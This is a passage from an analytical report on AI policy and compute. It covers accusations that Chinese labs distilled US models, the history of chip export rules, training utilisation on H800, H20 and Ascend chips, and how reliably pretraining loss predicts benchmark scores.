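By this count, DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. Lambert thinks the amount of text MiniMax may have collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

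Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. OpenAI made the accusation in a letter to the US House Select Committee on competition with China, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The White House addressed the issue in an April memorandum. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that by September, Anthropic was attributing more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone.

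That month, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

The three laboratories that Anthropic accused in February had not replied to Fox News when it published its story. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reports that in July Moonshot denied the Trump administration's claim that it built its Kimi K3 model through distillation, and credited its own innovations. China's government has rejected the accusations and said that American companies do similar things. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that Chinese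 officials defended distillation as a standard technique when they met American counterparts in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the student models improved. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them precisely. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) supports sanctions but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the effect of any one campaign.

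Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee in April that distillation does not fully explain the progress of Chinese laboratories. He pointed to their published research, including new attention designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot that reduce the compute needed for long texts. This research is good evidence that the companies innovate, but it doesn't show how much of any model's performance came from training on Claude's answers.

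Experts also disagree about reinforcement learning. Klein argued that distillation lets a competitor extract the abilities that a teacher gained through reinforcement learning. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, describes the opposing view that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, and that a teacher's text sometimes fails to improve a student at all. The R1 students partly support Klein, since they acquired much of their teacher's reasoning from text. But a developer that wants to improve on its teacher must still do its own training. Anthropic reports that the campaigns also used Claude to grade answers and generate practice tasks, which would support a student's reinforcement learning rather than replace it.

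Everyone making these claims has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells the model in question and supports export controls, while the accused companies have reputations to protect. A developer could settle much of the dispute by training the same model with and without the disputed data, but none of the public claims is based on such a comparison.

### Does large-scale distillation need chips?

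Anthropic argues that export controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training, because extraction at scale "requires access to advanced chips". IAPS makes the same argument but cites Anthropic for it, so it adds no independent evidence.

Simple arithmetic gives the argument little support for the extraction itself. Generating the answers takes a lot of compute, but the teacher's chips supply it, not the student developer's. Training on the answers takes much less. Suppose a student that uses 37 billion parameters per token, like R1, makes one pass over the 130 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected. This takes about 2.9 × 10²² operations, or 0.7 per cent of R1's estimated training compute. A hundred chips rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40 per cent utilisation would finish in just over eight days. Even a tight restriction would leave a large company with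 that many chips.

The argument is stronger for distillation from full probabilities, because a developer with its own copy of the teacher has to run it. In the earlier illustration, running the teacher took over three times as much compute as training the student.

A developer also needs chips to pretrain a student large enough to learn from a strong teacher, to run reinforcement learning, and to test which answers are worth training on. Restrictions severe enough to force developers to use smaller students would reduce what they gain from any teacher. Chip controls can therefore limit the benefit of distillation, but mostly by limiting pretraining and experiments, not by preventing a company from collecting and using a rival's answers.

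Anthropic adds that people who don't know about the distillation campaigns mistake Chinese progress for evidence that export controls are failing. A distilled model's score is poor evidence of what its developer could have achieved alone. But if distillation can make up for part of a compute shortage with few chips, the controls are less effective than planned for as long as developers can use the stronger models.

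### When access to the teacher changes

A chip restriction makes a developer's own compute scarcer without raising the price of a stronger model's answers, so the developer has more incentive to distil from that model. Restricting access to the stronger model reduces the gain from distillation, even if the developer's chip supply stays the same.

In the earlier worked example, ten times the compute adds 10 capability points, so a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute is 10 points behind if their methods are equal. If distillation is worth four times the compute, the gap falls to 4 points. Cutting off access to the teacher model brings it back to 10. Chips alone can't explain either change, because neither developer's supply of them has changed.

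A developer that lost access to a stronger model could keep using the answers it had already collected, so the loss would not take full effect at once. NDTV describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages. But old answers don't reflect abilities that only newer models have. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

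A developer can also switch teachers. In November 2026, Constantin reported that Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models as teachers once safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic began to slow its work. If the new teachers are nearly as good, Moonshot loses little, since in the formula from Busbridge and colleagues the teacher affects the student only through the teacher's loss. One company's safeguards deny a developer only the advantage that company's model has over the best available substitute, so a restriction works much better if all the leading companies adopt it.

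The first signs of an effect come from unnamed sources. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.AI delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November 2026. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. On 19 November, a US rule began to require licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing. The rule came too late to explain much of the delay, unless data centres had acted in advance. It could affect later releases, but its effects will be hard to separate from those of the safeguards.

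In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan said that safeguards against distillation mainly affect post-training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagship models. He expects limits on remote computing to affect the large pretraining runs behind the flagships. This fits the R1 figures, since the student models needed billions of tokens from the teacher on top of pretraining that may have used trillions.

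Governments can also link restrictions on distillation to export controls on chips. IAPS and Just Security both recommend measures that include the US Entity List, which limits exports to named organisations. A company added to the list for distillation would find it harder to buy chips. In June 2026, however, the Trump administration held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, although an interagency panel had approved the additions. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes the decision to a wish to avoid friction with Beijing.

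China may restrict access to its own models too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data with several models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes China's proposal in October to add AI technologies to its list of export controls, though it is not yet clear what would count as exporting a model. Such rules could keep future models from foreign developers, but those developers would still have the Chinese models they have already downloaded.

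## How much of a chip's rated compute reaches the training run?

The usable compute in a stock of chips depends on their utilisation:

utilisation = operations the training run needs / (chips × rated speed × time)

Export rules limit a chip's arithmetic speed, memory and connections. Limiting arithmetic speed lowers the chip's rated compute, but the rules can also raise or lower utilisation.

A chip's rated speed depends on the format of the numbers. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Nvidia's advertised figures are often double these because they assume that half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. The figures below are 16-bit speeds without skipping, unless the text gives another format.

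### Why chips sit idle

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a calculation performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, and it limits the speed the chip can reach:

speed ≤ the smaller of (rated arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The H100's memory moves 3.35 trillion bytes per second. At that rate, a calculation must perform about 295 operations per byte to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. If it performs fewer, its speed is limited by memory rather than arithmetic.

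Language models spend most of their operations multiplying a batch of b tokens, each represented by d numbers, by a d × d table of parameters. This takes 2bd² operations. With 16-bit numbers, the chip moves 2d² bytes of parameters and 4bd bytes of inputs and results, so the intensity is bd/(d + 2b). With d at 8,192, the highest possible speeds on an H100 and on the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, are:

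| Tokens processed together | Operations per byte | H100 (TFLOP/s) | H20 (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 98 | 327 | 148 |
| 4,096 | 2,048 | 989 | 148 |

Training processes thousands of tokens together, so arithmetic speed limits its large matrix multiplications, and the H100 does these 6.7 times as fast as the H20. Generating one token at a time is limited by memory bandwidth, and the H20 is slightly faster at it. The same contrast appears on a single type of chip. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that each H800 in DeepSeek's service reads about 4,026 new prompt tokens per second but generates only 1,850.

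Memory has become a tighter limit over time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years. At those rates, the number of operations per byte needed to keep a chip busy doubles about every two and a half years. Software that ran well on one generation of chips can therefore leave the next generation partly idle.

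Communication causes further delays. Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers spread them over many, and the chips have to exchange results. In a typical cluster, fast links called NVLink join the eight chips in a server (a node), and a slower network such as InfiniBand joins the nodes. A chip waiting for another chip's result sits idle unless it has other work to do.

Chips spend some time waiting because the work must be done in order. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. The last group waits for the first results to arrive, and the first groups run out of work before the last one finishes. With p groups and m small batches, a simple pipeline is idle for a fraction (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. For 16 groups and 64 batches, the idle fraction is 19 per cent.

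Chips and cables also fail, and one failure can stop the whole run. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. If each chip is equally likely to fail, a run with more chips stops more often. Replacing fast chips with a larger number of slow ones can therefore reduce utilisation even if total rated compute stays the same.

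### The limits in the US rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, has changed both which quantities it limits and where it sets the limits. Its first rule on AI chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence only for chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions, and also scored at least 4,800 for arithmetic, calculated as trillions of operations per second times the number of bits per operation. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, with 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992.

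Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. These chips had the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but a slower interconnect, at 400 gigabytes per second. Because of the slower interconnect, neither needed a licence, even though the H800's arithmetic score was more than three times the limit.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect test. It relied on the arithmetic score, now called total processing performance, and on performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a buyer could get the same computing power by combining many small chips, each just below the limit on total performance.

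| Date | Technical limit or decision | Effect on Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Interconnect of 600 GB/s or more, and a score of 4,800 or more | A100 and H100 need a licence; A800 and H800 do not |
| October 2023 | Score of 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92; a lower tier starts at 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | A800 and H800 need a licence; H20 does not |
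| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory sold separately, above 2 GB/s per square millimetre | None directly; Chinese chipmakers lose a source of memory |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 and any chip that matches its memory or interconnect bandwidth | H20 sales stop until licences follow in August |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review below a score of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s | H200 becomes eligible for a licence |

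Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just under the 2023 rule's thresholds. Its score is 2,368, where the threshold is 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, where the threshold is 3.2. The rule didn't limit memory or interconnect, so both were excellent. In April 2025 the US government restricted the chip in a letter to Nvidia, basing the restriction on bandwidth instead of arithmetic.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that this could shrink the performance gap between the best controlled chip and the best chip China could buy from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. That 6.7-fold improvement is the ratio of the H200's rated arithmetic speed to the H20's. The estimate compares single chips and accounts for neither utilisation nor the number of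 chips Chinese companies can obtain.

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| A800 | 312 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
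| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 750 to 800 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | about 780 GB/s |

By the manufacturer's specifications, Huawei's chip has about three-quarters of the H100's arithmetic speed and nearly the same memory bandwidth. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system connects 384 of these chips with fast links that extend well beyond a single server. The specifications don't indicate how much of that speed a training run achieves.

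Buyers also responded to the timing of the rules. In 2023 the Bureau defended its short notice periods by arguing that a six-month delay to the first rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes Chinese companies stockpiling chips whenever they expected new restrictions. When a rule takes effect, a developer may therefore already own chips that it can no longer buy.

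### Working out DeepSeek-V3's utilisation

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so this run shows what one developer achieved with chips designed around the 2022 rule. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters per token, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining. From these:

operations ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

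chip-seconds = 2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 ≈ 9.6 × 10⁹

speed per chip ≈ 343 TFLOP/s, or 35 per cent of 989

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the company, reports a higher 385 TFLOP/s, or 39 per cent. The usual count of six operations per parameter leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. Including it raises the count from 222 billion to about 250 billion operations per token, which accounts for the difference. The paper also gives 44 per cent for a count that includes comparisons with later tokens, which the model does not use. The utilisation of one run can therefore be 35, 39 or 44 per cent, depending on which operations are counted.

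DeepSeek's total of 2.664 million chip-hours may have been calculated from a measured training speed, not logged as the time the cluster was in use. It exactly equals the 180,000 chip-hours DeepSeek reports per trillion tokens multiplied by the 14.8 trillion tokens in the run. If the total was calculated this way, it leaves out any time lost to failures. DeepSeek describes the run as very stable and says it never had to return to an earlier version of the model, but that doesn't rule out hardware stoppages.

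Measuring against the chip's 16-bit speed also makes utilisation look higher, because DeepSeek did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers. Against the H800's 8-bit rating of about 1,979 TFLOP/s, utilisation is only 17 per cent.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on H100s with their full interconnect. With 405 billion parameters, about 15.6 trillion tokens and 30.8 million chip-hours, the same calculation gives about 342 TFLOP/s per chip, almost exactly DeepSeek's speed. The slower links may still have reduced DeepSeek's speed, because the two runs differed in other ways. Meta used 16-bit arithmetic for a dense model, while DeepSeek used faster arithmetic for a mixture-of-experts model, which needs much more communication. Isolating the links' effect would require training the same model on both chips, and neither company has published such a test.

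### How DeepSeek recovered lost speed

V3 has 256 small networks, called experts, in each mixture-of-experts layer, and sends each token to eight of them. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips. DeepSeek found that communication between nodes took about as long as the calculations. If the chips had communicated and calculated in turn, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

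DeepSeek reduced the time its chips spent waiting for data mainly by overlapping calculation with communication. Its software, DualPipe, pairs two batches moving through the model in opposite directions, so that a chip can calculate for one while it exchanges data for the other. If calculation and communication take equally long and overlap completely, the work takes half the time. But managing the communication occupied up to 20 of each chip's 132 processor groups (about 15 per cent), which could otherwise have been calculating.

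DualPipe also shortens the gaps in the pipeline. With 16 groups of chips, its formula gives 7 idle intervals, compared with 15 for a standard schedule, but it requires keeping two copies of the model's parameters. Zhao and colleagues measured the remaining gap at 2.06 seconds in a 19.9-second training step, or about a tenth of the chips' time.

DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. A token's eight experts could be on eight different nodes, which would mean sending it eight times over InfiniBand, the slow network between nodes. DeepSeek limited each token to four nodes, which at least halves this traffic in the worst case. The token crosses InfiniBand once for each node, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside. Even after Nvidia had slowed the H800's NVLink, it was still about four times as fast as each chip's InfiniBand connection. Tensor parallelism, which splits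 individual multiplications between chips, depends heavily on NVLink, so DeepSeek avoided it in training.

Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can in theory double the speed of a multiplication, and it halves the data that a chip sends when it passes tokens to the experts. But when an H800 adds up many 8-bit products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total, and in one of DeepSeek's tests this lack of precision produced errors of nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial totals to more precise parts of the chip after every 128 products, and gave small blocks of numbers their own scaling factors. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of that from 16-bit training.

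DeepSeek hasn't published how fast V3 would have trained without each of these techniques, so how much speed they recovered in total is unknown. The export rule also didn't create every problem they solved. The heavy traffic between nodes travels over InfiniBand, which Nvidia hadn't slowed down for the H800, so a developer with H100s would have faced much of it too. By the earlier asymmetry test, techniques that reduce NVLink traffic help the restricted developer more, while 8-bit arithmetic helps anyone whose chips support it.

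### Training on the H20

Engineering can bring a chip closer to its rated speed but not beyond it. Even in 8-bit arithmetic, the H20 is rated at 296 TFLOP/s, so an H20 running at that full speed would still be slower than DeepSeek's H800s were in practice. At the same utilisation, a developer would need about 6.7 H20s to replace each H800.

Gupta and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion for Chinese developers. They found that Tencent's documentation for its Hunyuan-Large model, released in November 2024, says the company trained it on H20s. The code shows that, to get more performance from these chips, Tencent used 16-bit arithmetic, a mixture-of-experts design, software that divides the model's parameters among many chips, and direct transfers between the chips' memories. Gupta and colleagues argue that such methods make controls based on hardware limits futile, and that the H20's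 large memory may be more valuable than fast arithmetic.

Tencent's model shows that a company can train a strong model on chips that the rule allowed. But Gupta and colleagues don't report how many H20s it took or how long they ran, and those numbers determine how much the restriction hindered training. Large memory reduces the need to split a model across chips, but it can't make up for slowness in the multiplications that dominate training. Also, only Tencent's own statement identifies the chip as an H20. The code could narrow it down only to a modern Nvidia data-centre chip, which might also have been an A100 or H100.

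A limit on the number of chips would be more serious for a developer in this position. If failures per chip were the same as in Meta's run, a cluster with 6.7 times as many chips would stop about every 28 minutes instead of every three hours. Frequent saving and automatic restarts would reduce the loss, but the developer would still need more power, cables and space.

### Training on Chinese chips

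Huawei has published the most detailed results for large training runs on its own Ascend chips. In April 2025 it described training Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 chips. That took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Huawei put utilisation at over 50 per cent. A month later, it reported 30 per cent utilisation for Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 chips.

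These figures suggest that chip supply and software may matter more than any basic inability of Chinese hardware to train large models. They also show that a design that saves operations can lose part of that saving through lower utilisation. But Huawei measured its own products, and its own engineers tuned the software, so other developers may not do as well.

The evidence from other companies is mixed. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. In January 2026 Z.ai said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend hardware. Training an image generator is a much smaller undertaking than training a frontier language model, so it remains unclear from this announcement whether outside developers can match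 Huawei's results at scale.

### Rated compute before and after a rule

The 2022 export rules probably lowered utilisation, while the 2023 rules probably raised it. Under the 2022 rules, the H800 kept its full arithmetic speed but had slower links for sharing results between chips. The 2023 rules led to the H20, which has much lower arithmetic speed but fast links. Per unit of arithmetic speed, the H20 has 15 times the H800's interconnect bandwidth and eight times its memory bandwidth. Its arithmetic units should therefore spend less time waiting for data, although needing more chips for the same total compute offsets some of that advantage.

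Suppose, for illustration, that developers achieve 40 per cent utilisation on H100s, 30 per cent on H800s and 50 per cent on H20s. Chips rated to perform 10²⁵ operations over a training run would then deliver 4 × 10²⁴ if they were H100s, 3 × 10²⁴ if they were H800s and 5 × 10²⁴ if they were H20s. An analyst who assumed 40 per cent for all three would overstate the training compute from the H800s by a third and understate that from the H20s by a fifth.

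The error would then affect estimates of algorithmic efficiency. If an analyst records only rated compute, any improvement in utilisation looks like an improvement in M, the efficiency of the developer's methods, even when loss responds to each operation as before. A change of chips could therefore produce an apparent break in M at a rule date. To avoid this, the analyst would need the model's size, token count and chip-hours, which DeepSeek published for V3. The number of imported chips and their specifications aren't enough to distinguish higher utilisation from more efficient methods.

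## Does the same pretraining loss always mean the same task performance?

Forecasters often predict a model's test score from its training compute in two steps. They use a scaling law to predict pretraining loss from compute, then a second curve, fitted to existing models, to predict the score from the loss. A compute restriction mainly affects the first step. The second step remains usable only if models with the same loss still get the same score after developers change how they reach that loss.

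### From compute to a score

The second curve is usually a sigmoid, or S-shape, because a score can't fall far below guessing or rise above some ceiling:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(k(L − L_mid)))

L_mid is the loss at which the score is halfway up, and k sets how steep the rise is. For the first step, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use Hoffmann's results in the form L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155). Suppose that a test with four options per question has a floor of 25 per cent and a ceiling of 90, with L_mid at 2.0 and k at 15:

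| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.29 | 26% |
| 10²² | 2.12 | 35% |
| 10²³ | 1.99 | 60% |
| 10²⁴ | 1.90 | 78% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.84 | 84% |

Every tenfold cut in compute raises reducible loss by 43 per cent, but the resulting drop in score depends on the starting level. The score falls by 7 points when the cut starts from 10²⁵ operations, by 25 from 10²³ and by 9 from 10²². A regression of scores on the logarithm of compute would therefore give a different slope for each group of developers, even though neither the curve from compute to loss nor the curve from loss to score had changed.

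### Evidence that the second step holds

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, and tested them throughout training on 12 sets of tasks. The scores of all three sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. Another 28 smaller models, trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, largely followed it too. Whether a developer reaches a given loss with a larger model or with more text seems not to affect task performance.

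On four harder tests, however, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2. The tests included MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). All 28 smaller models scored near chance on these four, so a forecaster with only those models could not have fitted a curve. Smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, showed the same threshold on MMLU.

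Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested the whole two-step forecast. Their second step is an exponential curve:

error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Gadre and colleagues fitted both steps to small models and predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to within one percentage point. Training that model took 20 times as much compute as all the runs used for the fit combined. But the average covered only 17 of 46 available tasks, those on which a model with 154 million parameters already scored at least 10 points above chance. They acknowledge that individual tasks are harder to predict.

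### Why single tasks are hard to predict

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined all 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. This count slightly understates how well the two-step method works, because the paper tests for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task whose scores follow a sigmoid can count as a failure. Most of the models were also small, and the harder tasks may have been too difficult for them.

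Small changes in the test also matter. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell as loss improved in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean trend in another group's. Gadre's version offered fewer answer choices, among other differences.

Some developers try to get closer to the task by forecasting the loss on its correct answers instead of the loss on general text. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite Meta's Llama 3 as an example. This helps, but getting from the probability of a correct answer to a score introduces a problem of its own, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

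A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2 per cent and the best wrong option 1 per cent, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. A larger model gives them 4 and 5 per cent. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct option but gets the question wrong.

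Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely results on each question tracked compute, using five model families and a dozen benchmarks. On the difficult science questions of ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. That share fell to 40 per cent when they compared the right answer only with the other options, and fell further when they scored each question as right or wrong. Forecasters would therefore need to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change, as well as that of the right one. Averaging over many questions and tasks should cancel some of this noise, which may be why Gadre's average was predictable when many single tasks were not.

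### Data or architecture?

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked which choices change the mapping. They compared losses on general text with losses on the correct answers to tasks, using over 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different stages of training). For any one training set-up, the two losses followed

L_task = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

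where the E terms are floors and K and κ are fitted constants. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture moved it slightly, and changing model size, the length of text a model can read at once, or the optimizer settings hardly moved it.

Four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and 8 billion training tokens, show the difference. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba belongs to another class of network, the state-space model. C4 is general web text, and FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational value:

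| Model and training text | Loss on general text | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Average over five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 4.75 |
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.88 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but the one trained on educational pages does far better on exam questions. It does slightly worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. No single loss figure could predict both results. Architecture also has some effect, since Mamba beats Llama by 0.16 on the task average after training on FineWeb-Edu, despite a slightly higher loss on general text.

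These results concern losses on correct answers, so they leave out the noisy step from those losses to accuracy that Schaeffer's team described. For example, the loss curve fits Mamba well on ARC-Challenge, although the model never scores above chance there.

Comparing models trained on different text also requires measuring their loss on the same text, and the choice of that text can decide the result. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when the researchers measured loss on C4, but at a lower loss when they measured it on computer code.

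When comparing model designs in *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) assume that equal loss means equal capability, but only if the training data is held fixed. They don't test this assumption. Very small differences in loss may not matter. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), two models with 130 million parameters differed by 0.017 in loss and by only 0.3 points in average accuracy on seven tasks, mostly within noise.

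The architecture tests by Mayilvahanan and colleagues covered only Llama, GPT and Mamba models, not mixture-of-experts models. A mixture-of-experts model stores far more parameters than it uses for each token, so it might recall facts better than a dense model with the same loss but do worse on problems that need a lot of calculation. If so, a developer who adopted this design to save compute would change the relationship between loss and performance in different ways for different kinds of task.

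### Equal loss, different results after fine-tuning

Most of the evidence for a stable link between pretraining loss and task performance comes from models tested straight after pretraining. Developers almost always train models further before release, and two models with equal loss can respond differently to that training.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated artificial text from known rules so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train several models to reach it. Larger models still did better on later tasks than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, and a model kept improving on those tasks after its loss had stopped falling. The better models were in flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Loss alone therefore can't explain task performance. The result is weaker evidence about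 real language models, whose loss is well above the minimum, and Liu and colleagues say that reaching the minimum on real text is currently impractical.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case in which more pretraining made a model worse after fine-tuning. OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, kept improving as its pretraining continued from 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored about 3 per cent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a test of following instructions and 2 per cent lower on science questions. It did no better than a tuned version pretrained on half as much text. Springer and colleagues attribute this to growing sensitivity, meaning that the longer a model is pretrained, the more it forgets when later training changes its parameters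 by a given amount.

They saw no such effect in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This may be because that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the effect in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. Few developers train large models on anywhere near that many tokens per parameter.

The damage from fine-tuning also depends on how the model is trained. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models and found that smaller steps preserved more of the original abilities, even when the models learned the new task equally well. They attribute the damage to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which leaves a model in a sharper region of the loss, where small changes to the weights do more harm. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*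 (2026) reports that the weight decay setting with the lowest pretraining loss does not always produce the best final model. In three of the five groups of models compared, some models with a lower pretraining loss did worse on downstream tasks.

### What a restricted developer would change

A chip shortage gives a developer reasons to change several of these choices at once:

| Choice | Likely change under a restriction | Effect on scores at a given loss |
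|---|---|---|
| Data mix | Stricter filtering; more text written by other models | Large, and different for each task |
| Model size | Smaller models | Little before fine-tuning; possibly lower scores after it |
| Training length | Small models trained for longer, because they need fewer chips to run | Little before fine-tuning; lower scores after it in extreme cases |
| Sparsity | More use of mixture-of-experts designs | Unknown |

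The data mix is the most important of these. If stricter filtering favours pages that help with exams or code, the developer's scores on those tests may rise while loss on general text stays the same. An analyst who measured the efficiency of the developer's methods by test scores would then record a gain, while one who used loss on general web text might record no gain or even a setback. Neither would be wrong, but the measured size of the developer's adjustment to the restriction would depend on which measure the analyst chose.

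Training length separately affects the first step, from compute to loss. Gadre and colleagues found that training a small model on more tokens than the balanced rule recommends changes the scaling coefficient but leaves the exponent about the same. The model ends up with a higher loss for the same compute, and its task score is about what you would expect at that loss.

### Why losses converge

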